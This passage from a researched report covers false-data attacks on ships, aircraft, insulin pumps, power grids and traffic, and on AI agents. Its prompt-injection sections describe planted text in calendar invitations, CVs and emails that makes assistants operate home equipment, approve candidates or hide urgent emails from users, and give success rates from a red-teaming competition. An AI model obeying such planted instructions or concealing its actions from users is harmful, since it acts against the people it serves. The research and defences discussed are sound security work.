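In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several independent analyses attributed the grounding to deliberate interference, though the operator had not confirmed it. According to gCaptain, other ships in the area had reported hours of interference the day before. A weekly report from the EU's maritime security centre, MSCIO (2025), recorded more interference on 22 May and advised crews to consider navigating without electronics.

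Early that year, the shipping analysts Windward found that ships' reported positions in the region were jumping by 6,300 kilometres, a figure that gCaptain gives as an average and Inside GNSS as an extreme. Any crew would notice an error that large. Someone who wanted to run a ship aground would need a much smaller error that fitted the ship's course, so that the crew would be less likely to notice it. Tailored data has the same advantage in a water plant.

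Two oil tankers, Adalynn and Front Eagle, collided off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that experts thought interference was a factor, while Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident.

The Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. The institute concluded that interference with satellite navigation had caused or contributed to groundings, collisions and fires, according to a summary in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026). Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn* (2026) reports that interference was already affecting hundreds of vessels a day before the war in Iran.

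When the war began on 28 February 2026, interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region in a day, according to the data company Windward. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another data company, counted 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, each typically lasting three to four hours. The two totals don't match, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

A week later, *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) described false signals that made ships seem to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. In November, jamming was still targeting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

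### False positions in the cockpit

*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference affected about 900 flights a day in April 2026. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, about one and a half times the 2025 monthly rate.

OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка* ("Digital trap"), which summarises an article in *The Telegraph*, gives separate figures for spoofing. It affected 27 flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Single-day counts are weak evidence of a trend, but these suggest that spoofing went from rare to routine within a year.

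An aircraft's other systems also use the satellite position. Spoofing can set the aircraft's clock wrong or trigger the terrain alarm's "pull up" warning when the aircraft is at a safe height. Pilots sometimes switch the alarm off. The head of the international pilots' federation told Hunt he feared crews would stop trusting such warnings, which would be most dangerous when a warning was real.

Crews can usually navigate by other means, such as ground beacons and inertial sensors, which track an aircraft's movement without outside signals. Experts cited by OBOZ.UA think spoofing is unlikely to cause a crash, but they are more worried about a deliberate attack on a single aircraft over mountains.

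Interference contributed to one disaster. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost satellite navigation near Grozny and could not land there in fog. It later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president said in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Two navigation experts told Hunt that the aircraft would probably have landed safely without the interference, although it was not the main cause of the crash.

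Attackers could also send pilots false written messages, such as one cancelling a clearance. The applications that exchange these messages with aircraft have weaknesses in authentication and encryption, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress. The Federal Aviation Administration also had no defined way to detect all radio threats in real time. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

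### Whether AI made the affected decisions

None of the published accounts of these incidents attributes an affected decision to a learned model. A terrain alarm compares the aircraft's position with stored terrain data, and pilots decide whether to obey it. On the ships, officers navigated with electronic charts, and conventional autopilots follow programmed rules. RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026), a surveyors' guide for the Gulf region, advises crews to rely less on autopilot where there is interference, so automation matters even without AI.

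The record is still relevant to AI because it shows that outsiders can send false input to many vehicles without breaking into any of them. It also shows how much safety depends on people who notice that something is wrong and have another way to navigate. A learned system that replaced them would need both abilities. It might compare its sensors faster than a tired pilot could, or it might follow a plausible false position. Incidents in which people made the decisions can't show which is more likely.

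Most of this interference is also crude. It reaches everyone in range and often gives absurd positions, such as showing a ship at sea to be at an airport. But according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's report, which Hunt summarises, spoofing can imitate a specific route. Ships have used such spoofing to evade sanctions or fish in protected waters, and pirates have used it to direct cargo ships into ambushes. The pirates tailored false data to a chosen victim for criminal gain, although they deceived sailors rather than an AI system.

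### Field evidence that is still missing

For cars, the biggest gap in the evidence is whether a false sign that changes the dashboard display also changes how the car brakes or steers. Researchers could test this by driving production cars past false signs on a closed track, at different speeds and in poor weather, and recording braking and steering as well as what the screen showed. They would also need to compare cars that rely on cameras alone with cars that check a map or a second kind of sensor.

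Both attacks on traffic lights took place in simulators. A trial on disused roads could show whether a city's equipment would accept the false reports and how soon its engineers would notice the queues.

Outside analysts may also struggle to prove that spoofing caused a ship to run aground. Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes them from the same satellite receivers that spoofing targets, so analysts have to reconstruct a ship's movements partly from false data. The ship's own radar and compass records would be better evidence, together with a log of whether a person, an autopilot or a learned model was steering.

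## Malicious data aimed at one person or one AI agent

Jamming and altered road signs affect whoever passes. An attacker can also choose one victim and send false data only to them. The false data might be an email for the AI agent that reads their inbox, a glucose reading for their insulin pump, or a text message offering cheap electricity. A false glucose reading could kill the victim. The text message barely harms the person who receives it, but it could cause a blackout if enough people in a city act on it.

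### Why language models follow instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous text. It predicts the next word or part of a word, and nothing in that process separates the instructions from the material.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older database problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Developers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

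His example is a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them, and it does.

*AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who can alter only what the agent reads, not the agent itself, its instructions or its tools. This closely fits the definition of tailored data, because the software works as designed and only the input is malicious.

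The danger grows when the model can take actions. *AgentSys* (2026) notes that agents often have powerful tools, and that an innocent user can trigger an attack by asking the agent to fetch something. An attacker can also plant the same text in many documents and mislead many agents without contacting any of them.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that planted text can make assistants based on Gemini, Google's language model, operate equipment in a real home. They used only their own accounts and devices in the attacks.

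The attacker in the study needed the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming events, the AI assistant read the title. After the victim thanked it, the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

Google had tried to stop one part of the assistant from triggering another. The part that read the calendar could only report to a central model, which decided what to do next. But the report included the attacker's text, and the central model followed it.

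The study covers 14 scenarios, including deleting appointments, locating the user and streaming video from their phone. The researchers rated opening the windows a critical risk on their own scale, partly because a burglar could climb in. They rated switching on the boiler or the lights two levels lower.

These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which re-examines one of them, notes that asking about the calendar does not guarantee that the planted text will take effect. Some users also accept invitations only from people they know. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes a description of such attacks as "exceedingly rare", though hard to defend against.

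The researchers reported the flaws to Google in February 2025. Google says it responded by asking users to confirm more of the assistant's sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding classifiers that look for planted instructions. It made these changes for all users before the study came out. According to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025), Google says it has fixed the specific flaws, but experts warn that similar ones remain a serious risk.

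Nassi and colleagues estimated that a fuller set of defences would cut the window attack from a critical risk to a medium one. They based this estimate on scores for the skill, time and equipment an attacker would then need, and did not test the defences against new attacks.

### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The tasks involved office work, shopping, programming, health care, finance and home automation. One attack aimed to make an agent operate a garage door.

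To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without telling the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message had to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3%. Every model failed at least sometimes, but the differences were large.

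| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success of attacks already known to work on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

The last row comes from a separate test, in which the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

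This kind of transfer matters for infrastructure because many organisations build their agents on the same few models. An attacker would still have to adapt the text to each agent's task and tools.

Even a 0.5% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. At 8.5%, it would take eight attempts. But real attempts are not independent, and no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so persistence may not be enough.

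Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because competitors could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. An outsider would usually have neither advantage. But competitors submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures, which lowers the rates. About 13% of the submitted attempts succeeded.

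Several companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped run the competition. The tested models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added later, was vulnerable to 16% of the known attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor.

Other tests have found much higher success rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites rates above 60% in two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and 50% to 80% against programming agents. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on a GPT-4 agent in InjecAgent succeeded only about one time in four. The rate depends on the model, the task, the quality of the attacks and what counts as success, so no single figure applies to all AI agents.

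### Office agents and industrial agents

Most of this evidence comes from agents that read emails, edit code or use websites. It shows that planted text can change what a language model does, but not that it could change the pressure in a pipeline.

*PLCBench* (2026) uses a setup closer to industrial equipment. It tests whether an AI agent can cause lasting physical effects when given access to the kind of small computer that runs pumps and valves, connected to a simulated process. The agent acts as the intruder, so the benchmark doesn't test prompt injection. That would require giving a plant's own agent a legitimate task and hiding instructions in a maintenance report.

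An industrial agent might be harder to attack, because it would read fewer messages from strangers and its tools could be limited to a few actions. It might also be easier to attack, because its designers may assume that any document on the company's network is safe, even though contractors, equipment suppliers and neighbouring utilities all send text into it.

Genie, the Californian control-room assistant described earlier, is somewhere between an office agent and an industrial one. The attack in the email scenario is the most relevant to it. If planted text made such an assistant leave an urgent outage out of its summary, the operator might never notice the omission.

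### Defences against planted instructions

Developers can train a model to give its official instructions more weight than anything it reads, or they can mark outside text as data. David C thinks such measures make attacks harder but cannot guarantee safety. He is more sceptical of filters that block suspicious phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted to the defences have easily beaten some whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

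Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. David C repeats a rule from other researchers that a model reading text from someone should have no more power than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to the front door lock, so a planted instruction to open the door would fail even if the model tried to follow it.

The rule makes an assistant less useful, because people want one that can read a message and then act on it. Google's requests for confirmation are a compromise, and they work only if users read them. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the weaknesses of agents that ask people for permission. Someone who approves 30 harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests and approve a harmful one.

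Nassi and colleagues suggest a more selective check, in which the system compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside data. If the assistant would open a window only because of a calendar title, the two results differ and the system asks the user. This would produce fewer requests than confirming every action, but it would also stop the assistant when it had a good reason to act on a message.

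### One patient's glucose readings

People with diabetes can use an automated insulin delivery system, in which a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and software adjusts the flow from a pump. A falsely high reading could lead to an insulin overdose, which can cause unconsciousness or death. A falsely low reading could cause the pump to deliver too little insulin, which usually does harm more slowly. Either error could result in the wrong dose whether the software uses a learned model or a formula that an engineer wrote.

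The best-known security cases involve commands to insulin pumps rather than false readings. In 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could change the settings of his own pump by radio. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone near a patient could do the same to certain Medtronic pumps, which about 4,000 Americans might still have been using. Medtronic recalled the pumps, and the agency knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. These cases fit the view that ordinary intrusion is the greater danger.

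Much of the harm false readings could do depends on dose limits. Suppose a patient's glucose is a healthy 120 milligrams per decilitre, one unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and false readings keep showing 240. To bring 240 down to 120, the software would calculate a dose of three units, which could be fatal if given.

| Limit on automatic insulin | Glucose after one dose | Glucose after two doses |
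|---|---|---|
| One unit per dose | 80 | 40 |
| One unit per dose, and no more until it wears off | 80 | 80 |

A level of 40 is dangerously low, so a limit on each dose only delays the danger if the false readings continue. A limit on the total amount of insulin active in the body is much safer. The numbers are invented, and they leave out food, the body's own responses and the hours insulin takes to work. Real limits differ between products and patients.

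Many systems also stop delivering insulin when they predict that glucose will fall too low. This protects patients well against ordinary dosing errors, but it usually relies on the same sensor. If the sensor's readings are false, the system may not stop when it should. A finger-prick test would reveal the problem, and a patient who felt shaky could eat something, but a sleeping patient might not notice the symptoms.

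False readings matched to one patient's history are the most literal case of personalised malicious data and the hardest to repeat on many people. Many attacks would also require getting close to the patient's device or breaking into the phone it communicates with. A flaw in an online service shared by many patients would remove that requirement.

Manufacturers already test dosing software on simulated patients, and US regulators have accepted one such simulator in place of animal trials since 2008. The same simulators can measure the effect of false readings. A result for one formula and set of limits is weak evidence about another, so the tests would be most useful if manufacturers ran them on each product, with the limits on and off.

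### False electricity discounts in London

An attacker may also be able to disrupt a power grid without touching its computers. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) modelled a false text message offering London households half-price electricity from 8 to 10 pm. People who believed it would charge their electric cars and run appliances when demand was already highest.

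The effect depends on how many people respond. The researchers showed such messages to 5,124 people recruited online and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message. Because people often overstate what they would do, the researchers converted the answers into probabilities in three ways, counting an answer of 5 as a 50%, 25% or 12.5% chance.

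They then simulated how the message would spread through social networks, assuming that the attacker first reached 10%, 20% or 30% of the population and that each recipient considered forwarding it to one to three friends. In the simulations, between 3.2% and 26.8% of people acted on it.

When 30% were reached at the start, the range was 9.4% to 26.8%. If 15% of residents owned electric cars, the resulting blackout would affect between 5.6% and 100% of residents. The survey cannot show whether the lowest or highest estimate is closer to the truth.

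The results depend even more on how much spare capacity the grid has. In another case, 17% of people acted on the message and 20% owned electric cars.

| Extra demand each line could carry | Residents who lost power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

For example, suppose a cable serves 100 homes that together use 200 kilowatts in the evening. With 10% to spare, it can carry another 20 kilowatts, and three cars charging at 7 kilowatts each would exceed that. If 20 homes have electric cars and 17% of the owners respond, that means about three cars. With 20% to spare, it would take six cars to exceed the limit, which is less likely to happen on any one street.

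Raman and colleagues had no detailed map of London's cables, so they assumed that cables follow the roads. They modelled only homes and left out any response by the electricity company. More generators would not help an overloaded local cable, but a public warning before the evening peak might. The study therefore shows what could happen on a heavily loaded grid, not how likely a blackout in London is.

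This attack involves no learned model. *Social Collective Attack Model and Procedures for Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests where an attacker could tailor messages. It distinguishes mass messages from ones aimed at particular users, and notes that an attacker might need a series of messages to change what people do.

### False traffic alerts in Chicago

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to roads. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020) showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident and asked how likely they were to take another route and to forward the message. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% answered 6 or more for taking another route, but only 55% did for forwarding the message.

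The team then simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with false alerts about ten locations. They proved that computing the most disruptive set of streets would be impractical for a large city, but a simple method for choosing busy routes still caused considerable disruption. When a quarter of drivers followed the alerts, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer. When three quarters did, the number rose to about 29,300.

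When half of drivers followed the alerts, 9.3% had a longer trip and 7.3% had a shorter one, because diverting traffic can free up other streets. The simulation assumed that the alerts kept working for 24 hours, but drivers might start to ignore them after passing a few of the supposed accidents.

### Whether people or AI are deceived

In the London and Chicago simulations, the attacker deceives people, and the danger comes from what those people then do. If a learned model forecasts electricity demand, it will receive accurate meter readings of the rising demand. The attack therefore manipulates a system that may contain AI without feeding false data to the AI.

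In the traffic study, Waniek and colleagues also describe a demonstration in which someone walked slowly along a road with many phones running Google Maps. The service treated the phones as cars in a traffic jam and directed drivers elsewhere. The phones reported their real positions, but the scene was staged to mislead the software. This counts as manipulating an automated system, just as disturbing a sensor's surroundings does.

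Automation could also turn the London attack into a direct attack on software. Raman and colleagues exclude homes where an automatic system schedules appliances, because nobody there needs to read a text message. But these systems rely on a feed of electricity prices, and a false price in that feed could switch on appliances in every home that uses it, without persuading anyone. In the London study's most optimistic scenario for the attacker, about a quarter of the population is persuaded, whereas software that acts on the false price automatically might respond almost every time.

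The calendar attack belongs in the same category because it turns on the boiler without first deceiving the user. If the same invitation reached thousands of homes, the boilers could add to demand as the cars do in the London study. In the example with 100 homes, seven 3-kilowatt boilers would overload the cable. Nassi and colleagues say that sending the invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort, although the boilers would come on at different times unless the attacker could coordinate them.

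### Harm per victim and the number of victims

The table compares the cases. A "public emergency" here means something like a blackout affecting 100,000 people or a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle.

| Target | Serious harm to one victim | Victims needed for a public emergency | Can the same data work on many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home assistant | Burglary or loss of privacy | Probably many thousands, acting at the same time | Yes, if they use the same assistant |
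| Operator's AI agent | Depends on its tools and on the operator | Possibly one | Only at sites with similar agents |
| Insulin system | Death | Probably dozens or hundreds in one area | Not easily, unless they share a service |
| Household that receives a false discount | A higher bill | Probably hundreds of thousands | Yes |
| Driver who receives a false alert | A long delay | Probably tens of thousands | Yes, within one city |

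These numbers are rough judgements, though the London study gives some basis for the estimate about households. Greater London has about nine million residents, so 9.4% acting on the false discount would be about 850,000 people, and 5.6% without power would be about 500,000. On a grid with more spare capacity, the attacker would need many more people to act on the discount.

The more an attack can harm each victim, the harder it tends to be to use on many people. False readings can cause an insulin pump to kill its user, but readings that fit one patient may look wrong for another. A discount message works on anyone with an electricity bill but does each person almost no harm.

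An operator's agent is the exception, because a single victim may control equipment that serves a whole city. It is in principle the most serious of these targets, but there is less direct evidence about it than about the others. Researchers could test the risk by putting an operator's agent in a control-room simulator, planting instructions in its incoming reports, and recording how often those instructions changed an action that reached the simulated equipment.

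## What stands between a wrong decision and physical harm

An AI's wrong decision harms people only if the command reaches the equipment and its effects aren't stopped in time. In the imaginary town with the water tower, false data might lead the model to keep the pumps running when the tower is nearly full. Software might reject the false data before the model uses it. If it doesn't, the controller beside the pumps could block the command, a separate switch could cut the power, an operator could override the command, or someone could drive to the pumps and turn them off.

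Each of these barriers stops some bad commands. How well they protect the town together depends largely on whether they all rely on the same information.

### Checks on incoming data

An input check compares a reading with its normal range, its recent values and other readings. It works well against broken sensors and crude forgeries. If the tower seems to gain two metres of water in a minute, either the sensor has failed or someone is falsifying its readings.

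False readings that agree with one another can go undetected, as the three-meter example showed. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, cites research in which an attacker could destabilise a conventional automatic controller without triggering the failure-detection software.

Making the check stricter also makes it reject more accurate data. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a model issues 10,000 commands a month and 10 of them rest on false data. A check that catches nine of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 raises about 109 alarms. Only about one in 12 is real, so staff may well stop taking them seriously.

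### Limits on commands

A simple program between the model and the equipment can block any command outside fixed limits. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, lists limits for robots on speed, force and distance from people. A waterworks might limit pressure or how often a pump can start.

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a limit can matter. The researchers simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. A central controller turned the turbines slightly away from the wind so that the slow air behind the front one would miss the rear one. The researchers then trained a second AI to falsify the readings of wind, power and turbine angle.

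In the worst case, a learned controller trained only with ordinary sensor noise produced 39% less power than turbines that simply faced the wind. It also commanded angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. A conventional controller was designed so that false data could at worst cancel the benefit of its steering, and under several of the attacks its output fell to about the level of turbines that faced the wind.

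That protection worked because the conventional turbines still had accurate wind direction data, regardless of how the attacker changed the other readings. A limit that depends on a falsified measurement protects much less. For example, a rule against pumping when the tower is 95% full is useless if the level sensor always shows 60%.

### Harm within the limits

Limits must leave room for normal operation, and an attacker can do harm without breaching them. Suppose the tower can hold 1,000 cubic metres, the limits allow anything from 300 to 950, and it now holds 800. Falsified forecasts keep predicting a fall in demand, so the model pumps 20 cubic metres an hour less than the town uses. After 24 hours, the tower holds 320 cubic metres and no alarm has sounded. If a fire then draws 100 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps supply, the water lasts a little over three hours instead of eight.

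False data can also wear out equipment by making controllers switch it more often. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated a local electricity grid whose controller was trained to resist falsified voltage readings. The controller kept every voltage within limits under two kinds of attack, but it switched equipment 8.69 times an hour under one and 6.24 times an hour under the other. Chung and Zhang report no switching rate without an attack, so how much wear the attacks added is unknown.

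Tjhay and colleagues found a similar inefficiency in their tests of a grid agent. When its data contained random faults, the agent usually kept the grid running almost as long as normal, but it took more actions to do so. Operators might notice this kind of harm only by tracking costs, repairs and reserves over weeks.

### Safety layers that work without the AI

An independent safety layer is a protective device or rule that works without the AI and overrides unsafe commands. In the town's tower, it could be a float that rises with the water and cuts power to the pumps when the tower is full. The float responds to the water itself, so a forged reading can't affect it.

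Engineers can also build this kind of protection in software. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a learned controller's behavior and switches control to a simpler, verified controller if something unexpected happens. *From bits to atoms* describes this as essential for machines whose planning software has no formal guarantee of safety. But if the monitor uses the same false readings as the AI, it may not detect anything unexpected.

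Even a fully independent device protects only against the dangers its designers had in mind. The float keeps the tower from overflowing but not from running empty.

A protective action can also make things worse. When a power grid is in trouble, operators may cut off some customers to save the rest, a practice called load shedding. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks that link distant parts of a grid so that small disturbances grow. In these simulations, cutting off the same customers ended one attack but worsened another.

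The researchers propose a learned model that uses ten seconds of grid data to predict which cuts would help. In 2,561 test cases, only 599 of the possible cuts would have stabilised the grid. The model found 68% of these, and when it predicted that a cut would help, it was right 95% of the time. That is much better than a fixed plan that ignores the type of attack, but it makes the last line of defence depend on a learned model and its data. All the researchers are affiliated with the company whose software ran the simulations.

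### Human approval

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that operators must be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also told operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved.

The agencies say language models should be kept out of safety decisions because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. In a summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) adds that operators should introduce AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. All of this advice is voluntary.

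The guidance's wording on safety decisions leaves some room for smaller predictive models, which some modern controllers already use to keep equipment in a known safe state. According to the guidance, operators may also later replace fixed safety thresholds in software with systems that detect unusual behaviour. These systems might catch more complicated faults, but unlike fixed thresholds, they would rely on a learned model that an attacker could try to fool.

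Human approval can stop commands that are within every limit but make no sense in the circumstances. An operator might know that a festival tomorrow will raise the town's water use above the forecast. Approval fails when the operator has too little time, or when the screen shows the same false readings that misled the AI. Where AI changes the control program itself, CISA suggests using a safety threshold or a separate sensor to trigger human review.

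### Manual operation and lost skills

Staff who can disconnect the AI and run the equipment by hand can stop almost any bad command if they notice the problem in time. In the 30 attacks on water facilities described earlier, operators who switched to manual control probably helped prevent contamination.

*BALLAST* (2026), a paper on defending industrial control systems, cites a review which found that most AI defences ignore how quickly a countermeasure must work to prevent physical damage. Staff who intervene by hand also need enough time to act. If a water tower has room for another 150 cubic metres and the pumps add 50 an hour, staff have three hours to turn them off. If a command could burst a pipe within seconds, staff can't intervene in time.

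CISA recommends a manual fallback but also warns about the loss of manual skills. That loss is a serious problem for the fallback, because staff have few reasons to practise running the plant when the AI is reliable. Approving an AI's commands is poor practice for working without it, although the agencies say that human oversight helps keep staff trained. They recommend training, written procedures and maintaining operating skills, but give no figure for how often staff should take over.

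Reverting to conventional automation avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on staff remembering how to run the pumps, but someone still has to update the program as the plant changes. The recommendation therefore makes sense only for operators who regularly use their fallback. A waterworks could run without AI for one shift a month and record how long the changeover takes.

### How barriers fail together

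Suppose that an input check, a command limit and a human operator each miss one bad command in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same command is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that all three barriers rely on the same false reading of the tower's level. A command that gets past one gets past them all, so one in ten reaches the pumps. That is 100 times as many as when the barriers fail independently, although no single barrier has become weaker.

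| Arrangement | Bad commands that pass |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three barriers that trust one false measurement | 1 in 10 |
| The same three, plus a fourth that also trusts it | 1 in 10 |
| The same three, plus an independent float that misses 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Three barriers that fail together for 10% of bad commands and independently for the rest | About 1 in 92 |

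The last row shows that even occasional shared failures can account for most of the risk. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. An attacker whose independent attempts each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of success needs 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, but only seven if each has a 1-in-10 chance.

These figures may understate the risk. An operator is likely to estimate miss rates from ordinary faults, but an attacker who knows the plant can choose false data that all three barriers are likely to miss. A cheap float that works on its own could protect the town better than another sophisticated check on the same sensor.

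### Training controllers to resist false data

Operators could also try to make the model itself harder to mislead through adversarial training, in which developers train it on falsified inputs. This often makes the model less accurate on genuine data, but some simulated controllers have done better.

Chung and Zhang trained a controller to manage voltages on a simulated grid with 123 nodes and 20 solar installations. Their simulated attacker knew the controller's inner workings and could change each voltage reading by up to a tenth of the normal voltage. The weaker attack calculated the false readings in one step, and the stronger one refined them over 20 steps. The table shows how often voltages strayed more than 5% from normal in 50 simulated days.

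| Controller's training | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| No false data | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Weaker attack | 0 | 257 |
| Stronger attack | 0 | 0 |

The controller trained without false data had 650 violations even when nobody attacked it. Both forms of adversarial training also slightly improved the overall score on unaltered data, perhaps because the controller had trained in a wider range of conditions. Adversarial training took more computing power.

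In the wind farm simulation, Quick and colleagues trained a controller and an attacker in turn, each against the other's latest version. Their best controller produced 7.9% more power than turbines facing the wind, even in the worst case they tested. But some later versions of the controller no longer worked well with honest readings or ordinary noise. The researchers stress that repeating the training from a different random start would almost certainly give different results. They tested only two turbines, in a narrow range of winds without turbulence.

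Training an AI agent against the wrong kind of attack may not protect it, and may even make it more vulnerable. Pan and colleagues trained a grid agent against random power-line disconnections, then tested it against a learned attacker that also disconnected lines. The agent survived 24 steps, compared with 46 for an agent without that training. Results varied enough between runs that the difference may be partly chance, but the training clearly didn't help.

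Chung and Zhang's perfect scores have a similar limitation, because their tests used the same attack methods as the training, with the same limit on how far readings could change. The scores don't show how well the controller would work against an attacker that waits for the worst moment, the kind that did the most damage in Tjhay and colleagues' study.

A robustness test can help even if nobody retrains the model. Tjhay and colleagues found that their agent's decisions were especially sensitive to readings from power lines and to the demand at one substation. An operator with limited money could protect those measurements first.

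### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Developers must take appropriate measures against tampering with training data (data poisoning) and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (adversarial examples). The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

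According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways, ships and aircraft come under separate product safety laws.

The EU AI Act's amended definition of a safety component, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that AI that only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no danger.

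A model that monitors water pressure for dangerous levels would probably qualify as a safety component. The model that schedules the town's pumps is harder to classify, because its purpose is to save electricity but a bad schedule could leave firefighters without water. An explanatory passage in the original Act adds to the uncertainty by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed to make it work. On that reading, Article 15 might cover the pressure monitor but not the AI that schedules the pumps.

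A listed system can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples, but not a complete list.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.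 That deadline could matter for city-run waterworks.

The European Parliament cited the need for technical standards as a reason for the delay. An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, defines useful properties, such as whether a system's output stays stable when its input changes. But Tjhay and colleagues note that it mainly suits AI that classifies things or predicts numbers, and doesn't specify how to score those properties. CISA refers operators to three AI security documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but warns that most current AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment.

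### Tests that would settle the question

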